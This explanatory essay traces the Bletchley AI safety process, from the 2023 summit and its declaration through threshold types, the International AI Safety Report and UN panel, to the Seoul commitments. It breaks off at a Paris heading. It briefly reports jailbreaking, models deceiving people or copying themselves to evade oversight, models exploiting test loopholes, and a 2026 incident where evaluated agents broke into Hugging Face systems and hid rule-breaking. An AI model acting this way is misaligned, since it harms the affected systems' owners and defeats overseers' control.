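# Building a shared international understanding of frontier AI risk: the Bletchley process and the problem of agreeing on thresholds

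## What did the 2023 Bletchley summit set out to do?

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), hosted by the United Kingdom at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people attended, including government leaders, ministers, company executives, academics and representatives of civil society. On the first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most advanced AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and they resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of that danger. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to collaborate on testing new models. This summit, the ones that followed, and the scientific and testing work attached to them make up the Bletchley process.

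The UK, as host, sought an international statement on the nature of AI risks rather than binding rules. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in a speech on 26 October that the UK would press for the first such statement but would not "rush to regulate", as LBC reported in *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*. He added that countries should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". On this view, governments needed to be able to assess the danger themselves, and legislation could come later.

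### General-purpose models and the idea of a frontier

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Developers specify a learning process that adjusts these numbers until the program performs well at some task. For a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, the task is to predict the next word in a text. After training on millions or billions of documents, such a model can also translate, write computer code, answer exam questions and summarise reports. Developers call this stage pre-training, and it uses most of the computing power, or compute. In a second stage, fine-tuning, they train the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data so that it behaves as they and their users want.

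A general-purpose model can handle a wide variety of tasks, while narrow AI does one or a few. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the structure of proteins. Most general-purpose models are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and other people can adapt to many uses.

*Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government published a week before the summit, explained why the most advanced AI models worried officials. The compute developers used for training had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade. Developers could forecast from the amount of compute and data how well a model would predict the next word, but not which practical abilities would come with the improvement. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored below most humans on calculus questions, and GPT-4, which followed within months, scored around the human median. Users often found abilities that tests before release had missed.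 Developers also could not determine a model's abilities by looking inside it, because its hundreds of billions of parameters do not correspond neatly to concepts a person can understand.

That left evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The officials described evaluation of frontier models as ad hoc, with no established standards. They also had doubts about safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, restricting access to it or protecting it from theft. Users had already got round refusals by rewording their requests in simple ways, a practice known as jailbreaking.

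The word "frontier" had entered the policy debate a few months earlier. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) applied it to highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, and one that escapes human control by deceiving people. They argued that such models needed their own regulation because dangerous capabilities can arise without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent harm once a model is in use, and a model can spread, through theft or open release, to people who could never have built it.

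Some of the paper's 24 authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, which were building the kind of models the paper was about. In a summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged that readers might suspect a bias towards the companies' interests, and called that suspicion healthy.

The authors did not all agree on the definition. Defining frontier AI by its potential danger suited the purpose of regulation, but someone then had to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules covered it. Some authors would have preferred to define the frontier as the development of novel and broad capabilities, whether or not anyone had shown them to be dangerous. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introductory guide to the meeting, also defined frontier AI by capability, as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the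 capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. Which models fit this definition changes with every major release, and its scope was unclear from the start. The Gradient Institute (2023) said that ChatGPT did not qualify, while the British discussion paper listed the models behind ChatGPT as examples.

### Five objectives and two kinds of risk

The UK government published five objectives for the summit on 4 September 2023. In plain words, the participants were to:

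1. reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act on them;
2. settle how countries would go on working together, and how that work would support national and international rules;
3. consider what individual organisations, chiefly the developers, should do to make frontier AI safer;
4. find subjects for joint research, including how to evaluate models and what new standards to write;
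5. show how safe development would let people everywhere benefit from AI.

None of the summit's five objectives called for a limit on what a model may do. The third and fourth came closest, because the third covered measures organisations should take, which have to apply to some models and not others, and the fourth covered standards, which have to specify what counts as meeting them.

The officials then narrowed the subject to two categories of risk in the introductory guide. The first was misuse, such as someone using a model to help carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, or to interfere with a critical system. The second was loss of control, where an advanced system acts against the values and intentions of the people responsible for it. The guide also covered misinformation, bias and mass automation, but the government held that existing international processes and national policy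 were better ways to address them. It said it did not want to duplicate the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and the G7 group of large economies.

Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, objected to this emphasis on catastrophe. Both were fellows of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and one of them had joined the United Nations' new advisory body on AI. They attributed the emphasis partly to the influence of American technology companies, and thought it drew attention away from election disinformation, copyright infringement and other harms already affecting people. They also suspected that distant, ill-defined risks made agreement easier, because governments would have quarrelled over the nearer ones.

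The government's reply about duplication has some merit, since the Council of Europe was then negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. But Hall and Ray's second point is hard to dismiss. Acknowledging a danger that nobody has yet measured commits a government to little, so wide agreement on such a danger is weaker evidence of common purpose than the number of signatures suggests.

They also complained about attendance. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Turkey all sent representatives, but most of the participants from outside government came from European and American institutions. Organisers told many of these participants about their places a month or less before the summit, when a British visa took three weeks on average. The Chinese delegation also called for developing countries to have a larger role in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China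 calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

### What the Declaration contains

The governments brought the wider harms back into the text they agreed. Near the beginning of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), before turning to frontier AI, the signatories listed human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and transparency among the matters that need attention, and called all of them critically important.

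The signatories adopted the British definition of frontier AI, which covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day, and added narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm. They traced the risks to deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, and said both are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. The declaration's best-known sentence refers to a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". By signing it, governments accepted that such harm was possible, but they did not estimate how likely it was or describe what would make a harm serious or catastrophic.

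The Declaration's agenda for future work has two parts. First, the signatories would identify risks of shared concern and build a shared, evidence-based understanding of them, updating it as capabilities grew. Second, they would build "respective risk-based policies", collaborating as appropriate and recognising that their approaches "may differ" with national circumstances and law. Two governments could therefore read the same test results and both keep to the Declaration, even if one banned a model and the other allowed its release.

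Qualifications of this kind run through the text. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur a total of five times, and the reference to national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks occurs twice. The signatories came closest to the question of limits when they noted, in one of these passages, that countries could classify and categorise risks, where appropriate, based on their own circumstances. They said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities.

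Such a mixed group probably would not have signed anything firmer. The European Union was preparing a comprehensive AI law. The United States had voluntary commitments from companies and a two-day-old presidential order, and the UK had ruled out hasty regulation. China had just put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative. Two weeks before the summit, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. All these governments could sign the Declaration without changing their laws. New Zealand joined on the same terms in October 2024.

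The Declaration therefore contains no numbers for computing power, the probability of an accident or the scale of a harm, and it never uses the word "threshold". It does not require models to pass any test or developers to have any safeguard, and it does not oblige anyone to stop training or withhold a model.

### Four kinds of threshold

A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer or a government must apply more scrutiny, add safeguards or call a halt. People who write about AI risk use the word for several different things.

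A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, used to train a model. It works like a rule limiting learner motorcyclists to small engines. Engine size is a rough guide to danger, but anyone can check it before the motorcycle leaves the shop. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, as a possible threshold.

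A *capability threshold* is an ability that makes specified safeguards necessary once a model has it. Similarly, when a dog learns to jump the garden fence, its owner needs a higher fence, whatever the dog's size or breed.

A *risk threshold* combines a probability with a severity of harm. For example, a sea wall might have to keep the chance of a flood reaching the town below one in 200 in any year. The threshold applies to the risk that remains with the wall in place, so a better wall can bring a dangerous site back within it.

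A *red line* is a capability or use that is unacceptable no matter what safeguards are in place, just as a drunk person may not drive even a short distance on an empty road.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, described how a developer could set risk thresholds before training a model and commit to particular safeguards at each one. The developer would then assess the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and would prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Each threshold was to be based on observations specific enough for different observers, given the same information, to agree on whether a model had reached it. The paper used "risk threshold" loosely, applying it to dangerous capabilities as well as to levels of risk. It also acknowledged that the science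 of evaluation was too young for any fixed set of tests to detect every risk reliably.

The officials called their document a potential menu of measures for a very small number of companies and mandated none of it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published safety policies on the same day, at the government's request. These policies were the summit's main result under its third objective, and each company could choose its own measures.

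### The testing statement of 2 November

The second day produced a more practical text with fewer parties. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair of the summit, lists the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. The Chinese government and Chinese companies are not listed.

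| | Bletchley Declaration | Statement on safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 November 2023 | 2 November 2023 |
| Governments | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU |
| China | Signed | Not a party |
| Companies | None | 10 |
| Main subject | Shared understanding of risk | Evaluation before and after release |
| Limit on what a model may do | None | None |

The participants recognised the need to assess new models rigorously before and after release for risks to national security, public safety and society. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders, and not only developers, evaluate models. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity, to share results, if they could do so securely, with countries where a model would be used, and to work towards shared methods and, "in due course", shared standards. As its contribution, the UK launched an AI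 Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. Its first job was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024.

Ministers described the result in stronger terms than the testing statement supports. Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" on testing models before their release (Sandle, Coulter and colleagues, Reuters). The government, in a ministerial statement of 9 November, spoke of a joint agreement to test models before and after rollout (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). In the testing statement, governments only "plan" to act, and some plans depend on their circumstances. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. They did not agree on which tests to use, on what result would count as a failure, or on holding back a model that failed.

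China's exclusion was deliberate. When asked about it, Sunak defended the decision to include China in only part of the meeting, which he said fitted a policy of engaging where possible while protecting Britain against risks. Early reports said the Chinese delegation took no part in the second day. China's science ministry then said that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting that day, although Britain had not listed China among the participants and Wu was missing from the group photograph (The Japan Times, 2023). So China took part in some of the talks on 2 November but was not a party to the testing plan.

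The division reflected how sensitive each subject was. A country can agree that a risk exists without revealing anything, but testing may require it to show other governments what its companies' best models can do, so the statement speaks of cooperation among governments with "aligned interests". Henshall and Gordon (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, found the same tension in the opening session, where Wu defended the open release of models and declared that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, took the remark about rights as a reference to the chip restrictions.

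### Where the participants already differed

On 1 November participants also discussed the risks and possible responses in eight roundtables. The UK government published the chairs' notes as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The notes show where participants disagreed but do not attribute any opinion to a country or company.

One disagreement was about the gravest risks. The roundtable on loss of control, under Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, concluded that current models posed no existential risk, that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human oversight, and that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models. The roundtable on AI in society, under Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, used "existential" in a different sense and said that frontier AI as then known already posed an existential threat to democracy,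 human rights and equality. People who disagree this much about which risks are gravest will want to set limits in different places.

On misuse, the roundtable led by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne judged that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. Specialists use the term "uplift" for the extra ability a person gains from a model, compared with the tools available without it. The roundtable's notes contain no measure of uplift and no guidance for governments on when it becomes intolerable.

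Opinions also varied on how far developers should go. Teo's group thought that greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or potentially even a pause, might be suitable in the near term if governments could stop bad actors from evading them. The group on companies' policies, under the British minister Michelle Donelan, recorded a continuing debate about how much to increase capabilities, if at all, and whether the increase was inevitable. Its members agreed that companies needed to improve their policies within months and that these policies could not replace government standards.

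Participants also disagreed about open release. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it and alter it. The roundtable led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences acknowledged the benefits for transparency and research, but pointed out that nobody can withdraw such a model if it turns out to be dangerous. The scientists' roundtable, led by the British chief scientific adviser Angela McLean, asked for the subject to be discussed "but not too heatedly". It also wanted the companies that sell AI to remain responsible for proving that it is safe.

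Some participants wanted to go further. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a suggestion that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until it is proven safe. This presumption could apply to the models of 2023, or only to models that reached certain capability thresholds, which would act as "gates" before release. Others proposed that governments test models early in training, or set standards for how often a system may fail or surprise its users. Several participants expected voluntary commitments to eventually need a basis in law, and the participants agreed on the need for common international safety standards that are scientifically measurable.

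In November 2023, the summit's participants agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, which the British government had commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead. The harder proposals appear in the chair's summary. The participants adopted none of them and put them off to the next two summits, which South Korea was to co-host within six months and France to host about a year after Bletchley. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, in *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, dismissed the outcome as a jumble of "commonplace platitudes". That is a defensible description of the Declaration's prose, but it overlooks the proposals in the chair's summary.

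## What would it mean for states to share an understanding of the risk?

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration undertook to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of frontier AI risk, but they did not define it. Governments could have any of four things in common:

- a vocabulary, so that officials in different countries mean the same thing by "frontier AI" or "loss of control";
- evidence, such as experiments, test results and records of incidents, that they all accept as sound;
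- an estimate of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be;
- a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, given what it would cost to reduce it.

Governments can accept the same evidence and still disagree about how large the risk is, or agree on its size but not on how much risk is tolerable. To set a common threshold, they need at least some agreement on how much is tolerable.

### The example of biological weapons

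Officials worry that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. Two governments can fairly easily agree to call this help "uplift", as specialists do, and both can accept that researchers should measure it.

States can also accept the same evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed this evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of the report that grew out of the Bletchley summit. They found that general-purpose models can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In controlled studies and on new benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), AI systems appeared to give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, although larger studies need to confirm this. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would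 help novices develop such weapons.

The two governments may still estimate the danger differently without either misreading the evidence, because it leaves important questions open. Researchers do not know how much the difficulty of obtaining materials holds attackers back, and they disagree about whether models mainly help novices or make existing experts more efficient. A government that thinks most would-be attackers lack knowledge will expect a model to make an attack much more likely, while one that thinks they lack materials will expect little change. Studies of how AI affects actual weapons development could settle the matter, but they are rare, expensive, and limited by law and ethics.

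Some invented figures show how far apart the estimates could be. Suppose that, without AI, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a deliberately caused pandemic that kills ten million people, or an average of 10,000 deaths a year. AI would add another 10,000 deaths to that average if it doubled the chance, but only 100 if it made the pandemic 1% more likely.

Suppose better studies persuade both governments that the true addition is 1,000. They can still disagree about whether to tolerate it. One government may expect the same models to speed up vaccine research and save more lives than that. The other may have weak hospitals and no AI industry, so its people would suffer much of the harm and get few of the benefits. It might also refuse to compare averages because it believes steady benefits cannot make up for a chance of catastrophe. More experiments on models will not resolve this disagreement,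 because it concerns values and who bears the risk.

Even agreeing on a vocabulary takes work. At Bletchley, two roundtables used "existential" in different senses. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for the results of widespread AI use, such as disruption to the labour market, but note that the European Union's AI Act uses the term for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

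"Loss of control" is a more serious case. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of scientists that the United Nations (UN) created in 2025, defines it more broadly in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. If an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to pursue a goal, evaded its operators for a weekend before they shut it down, officials using the UN panel's definition could record a loss of control, while officials using the narrower definition would not.

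### Why it matters what other governments accept

At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But their speeches do not show which evidence each government accepts, and other governments need to know that before they can rely on that government.

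Suppose two rival governments have each privately concluded that a certain kind of model is too dangerous to release. Each would hold its companies back if the other did the same. But if each believes the other is unconvinced, each will expect the other to go ahead, and restraint will look like giving up an advantage for nothing. Both may then allow their companies to release such models, even though both think it unwise.

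Two governments that are willing to cooperate on frontier AI risk can still fail to do so if they lack what game theorists call common knowledge: each accepts the evidence, each knows that the other accepts it, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Governments can create common knowledge by accepting the evidence in public and in one another's presence, but not through better secret briefings. Common knowledge is not always enough, since a government may prefer to race ahead even when its rival would stop.

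Public acceptance also makes it harder for governments to plead ignorance later. At the launch of the UN panel's first report in July 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments that "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). He was describing an aspiration, since a government can receive a report without agreeing with it.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

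The UK initially commissioned the report for one year. Bengio's team presented an interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

Governments take part mainly through an Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one representative (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The nominees can be working scientists. Australia, for example, chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025).

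The 29 countries include China but not the United States, which has the most leading developers. American academics helped write the report and American companies commented on it, but the United States had no official nominee. This limits how much other governments can learn from the report about what the US government accepts.

The work goes through four stages:

1. A team of more than 30 writers drafts the chapters.
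2. Outside specialists review the early drafts.
3. The Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society comment on a combined draft. The companies that commented in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
4. The writers consider the comments and adopt those they find appropriate.

Nobody outside the writing team has a veto. The advisory panel gives only technical feedback, and Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the text.

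When experts disagree, the writers describe the disagreement rather than negotiate a sentence that everyone can support. They also list evidence gaps for each risk. Members of the advisory panel have also been able to register dissent. The Irish representative objected in the interim edition that its general tone was "excessively negative", according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). Readers can therefore easily find where experts disagree, but not where governments do, because the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that support it.

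Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. Pouget and colleagues, a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the University of Oxford, defended this kind of restraint. In their view, a scientific body that prescribes solutions risks its credibility and gets drawn into international politics.

The ministers' forewords to the 2026 edition show how withholding recommendations can help. Kanishka Narayan of the UK wrote about trust, adoption and prosperity. Ashwini Vaishnaw of India wrote about inclusion, responsible openness of models and fair access to computing power. Both could endorse a report that describes the benefits and dangers of open-weight models, but one of them might not have endorsed a recommendation to restrict such models. Bengio and colleagues also describe the choice between restricting biological AI tools and supporting their development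 for beneficial uses, and leave it to governments. The report can therefore help governments share evidence, and to some extent estimates, without requiring them to agree on what is tolerable.

### What the 2026 edition treats as settled

The 2026 edition has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition and covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, and leaves such broader concerns to others, including the UN panel. It uses evidence published before December 2025.

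| Subject | What Bengio and colleagues treat as established | What they treat as disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Capabilities kept improving, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous work | Whether progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue or accelerate |
| Biological weapons | Models can provide detailed, expert-level information | How far a lack of materials stops attackers, and whether novices or experts gain more |
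| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-associated attackers already use AI | Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more |
| Loss of control | The systems of 2025 could not cause it, but showed early signs of the relevant capabilities | How likely it is, with opinions ranging from implausible to a plausible cause of human extinction |
| Testing | Models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them | Whether tests for biological and chemical risks overstate or understate the danger |
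| Employment | AI had not reduced overall employment | How many jobs AI will eventually replace, and whether new jobs will make up for them |

Most of the settled findings are about what AI systems can do or how people already use them, while most of the open questions are about how much harm will follow. Governments that accept the whole report will therefore share much of the evidence but still lack a common estimate of the risk.

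The writers tried to narrow the gap by including forecasts of future capabilities, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. On loss of control, experts differ about which capabilities future systems will have, whether the systems will tend to use them against human control, and whether people will deploy the systems where they could do so. A capability forecast helps with the first question, but someone who is confident that operators would notice and stop a dangerous system could accept the forecast and still consider the risk small.

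### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. According to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, the UN held an open call for applications, allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Two members are American, two are Chinese and one is Russian, whereas the advisory panel behind the International AI Safety Report includes no Americans.

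The members first met in March 2026, elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covered benefits as well as risks, and subjects including education, jobs, child safety and minority languages. It warned that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and methods of managing risk could lead to catastrophic outcomes, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. The report reflects a broad consensus, but members don't have to endorse every point.

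The UN panel reached much the same position on biological weapons as Bengio and colleagues had in February. Its members wrote that AI is steadily lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. They assessed what terrorists and other private actors might do, but not the weapons programmes of states, because the General Assembly had excluded military uses of AI from the panel's mandate.

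The agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it may seem. Bengio leads one group and co-chairs the other, two of the UN panel's members were also senior advisers on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and the UN panel cites that report as a source. The agreement is more useful as a sign of what scientists from many countries are willing to endorse.

Chinese state media also reported the warnings. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The Chinese government evidently did not mind its citizens reading this, but the article does not commit the government to Bengio's view.

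### Should governments approve the science?

Many people have compared the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and its original task included identifying elements for a possible climate convention, as *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025) recounts. Scientists write the full IPCC reports. Representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

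| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments do | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Appoint the members | Help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary |
| Who has the final word | The chair and writing team | The members | Governments on the summary, scientists on the full report |
| Usual interval | One year, with shorter updates | One year, with thematic briefs | Five to seven years |

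Line-by-line approval creates the common knowledge that the two AI reports lack, because each government has accepted each sentence of the summary in front of the others. Geden (2025) observed that the approved text becomes an official view of climate change, which governments usually do not question when they negotiate under the UN's climate convention. Negotiators can then argue about who should cut emissions, and by how much, without first arguing about whether the planet is warming.

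Approval also has drawbacks. It takes a great deal of time and requires every government to have people who understand the subject. Governments may bargain over the wording, a danger that is greatest where the science is least certain, such as in judging how likely a future event is. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. Oweke adds in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

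These drawbacks would probably be greater for AI. A few companies hold much of the most important data, and a finding about what their models can do may affect national security and trade. In an approval session on biological weapons, governments might quickly agree that models can explain laboratory methods, because companies' own tests show it. They would struggle to agree on any sentence about how much more likely an attack has become. Approval would therefore work better for the evidence than for the estimate of risk, which is harder to share.

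Pouget and colleagues recommended that the UN involve governments closely and publish broad reports every few years, while independent scientists elsewhere produced a narrower annual assessment of advanced AI. They warned that a purely scientific UN process could dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council approve the UN report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus.

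The General Assembly chose a more independent panel. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that the bloc wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. No UN body now reviews or approves the panel's findings. The General Assembly also let the panel write its own rules of procedure, whereas governments set the IPCC's rules.

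The UN panel's independence helped it publish its first report within about four months of its first meeting, and meant that no government could delete a sentence. Independence does not remove every source of pressure, though. Oweke points out that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Governments can also ignore findings they dislike, because they never agreed to the text. There are now two independent scientific assessments of AI risk, but governments have not jointly approved any assessment. Pouget and colleagues regard a shared scientific understanding as necessary but not sufficient for progress on problems such as climate change, and governments have so far only partly reached one on AI.

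### Can a yearly report keep up?

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl conceded the most common criticism of their own work, that a single annual report could not capture the pace of change. They announced the first "Key Update" to the 2025 edition, meant to give policymakers timely evidence while keeping the standards of the full report.

The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three- to eightfold in a year. Over a five-year cycle like the IPCC's, even the slower rate would multiply it by about 380.

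The findings on cyberattacks soon became outdated. Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting evidence before December 2025 and published in February 2026. By April, according to the UN panel, new models could reproduce 83% of the known software flaws in a standard test, up from 67% for the previous generation and 23% a year earlier. At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, developers using advanced models fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

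But parts of the February report remained current. It had said that the same skills help attackers and defenders, and that nobody knew who would benefit more. The UN panel described the same tension in July. The criticism is therefore right about measurements of what models can do, which may be accurate for only a few months. It applies less to definitions, explanations of how harm could happen and lists of what researchers do not know. Governments need these to interpret each new measurement.

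In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel published an interim brief about the breach on 21 September, during the General Assembly and well before its next annual report, which is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027. The panel found that current training methods can leave agents pursuing aims that nobody set, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it. It added that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents.

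The brief updated an important part of the February report, in which Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control that people could not easily reverse. People stopped the breach, so it does not disprove this, but it shows that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it can occur together outside a laboratory. A government that relied only on the February report would have missed that.

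Thematic briefs are faster to publish than annual reports, but Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny, and the UN panel released the September brief unedited. The briefs are also not always about danger. The second, in November, advised countries that they could build AI capacity without frontier models, for example by adapting open-weight ones, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Governments have even less time to examine and accept a brief than an annual report, so they are least likely to have jointly accepted the evidence that is published fastest. The division of labour that Pouget and colleagues proposed would ease this problem, with governments approving the findings that change slowly and scientists updating the rest.

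But publishing more often would not fill the largest gaps, because scientists can only pool evidence that someone has collected and is willing to share. The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report relied entirely on published sources, and its writers could not use classified or company data. According to the UN panel, government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to give them. For biological weapons, some developers withhold results because the details could help an attacker, and no one has yet done the large studies that might bring governments' estimates closer together.

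## What have later summits added, and who has signed?

At Bletchley, governments left the question of limits to later summits. Since then, they and the leading companies have signed several joint texts on advanced AI, none of which is legally binding or sets a common threshold. Governments came closest in Seoul in May 2024, when they agreed to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. They did not propose any by then, although just over half of the companies that had accepted the same deadline met it.

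### Seoul, May 2024: two promises with one deadline

South Korea and the UK held the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The ten countries that had backed the Bletchley testing statement, together with the European Union, signed the Seoul Declaration, a general text on cooperation. Two other texts dealt with thresholds.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more joined later (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA). Each company promised to:

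1. assess the risks of its frontier models, including before training and before release;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated;
3. explain how its safeguards would keep the risk below those thresholds;
4. not develop or release a model at all if no safeguards could do so;
5. publish a safety framework covering these points before the summit in France.

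The fourth promise goes further than anything in the Bletchley texts because it commits companies to stop. But each company sets its own stopping point. It may define this threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by how people will use the model. One company could therefore promise to stop at a certain ability and another at a certain probability of harm, and both would keep the commitment even though nobody could tell which was stricter.

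The companies also agreed that their thresholds should align with any relevant international agreements their home governments had joined. No international agreement set a limit for frontier models, so this clause would have little effect until governments agreed on one.

On the second day of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed in the Seoul Ministerial Statement to identify thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model would be severe without appropriate mitigations. They would work with companies, researchers and civil society, and develop proposals before the summit in France. They gave two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks: giving terrorists and other non-state actors meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by the model copying itself without permission.

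China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement, so it did not join the effort to find common thresholds. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, did sign the company commitments, promising to set its own thresholds. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, later did the same.

The two Seoul texts could have worked together. Companies would publish their thresholds, governments would propose common ones, and the companies would then adjust theirs to match.

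### Paris, February 2025: from safety to action

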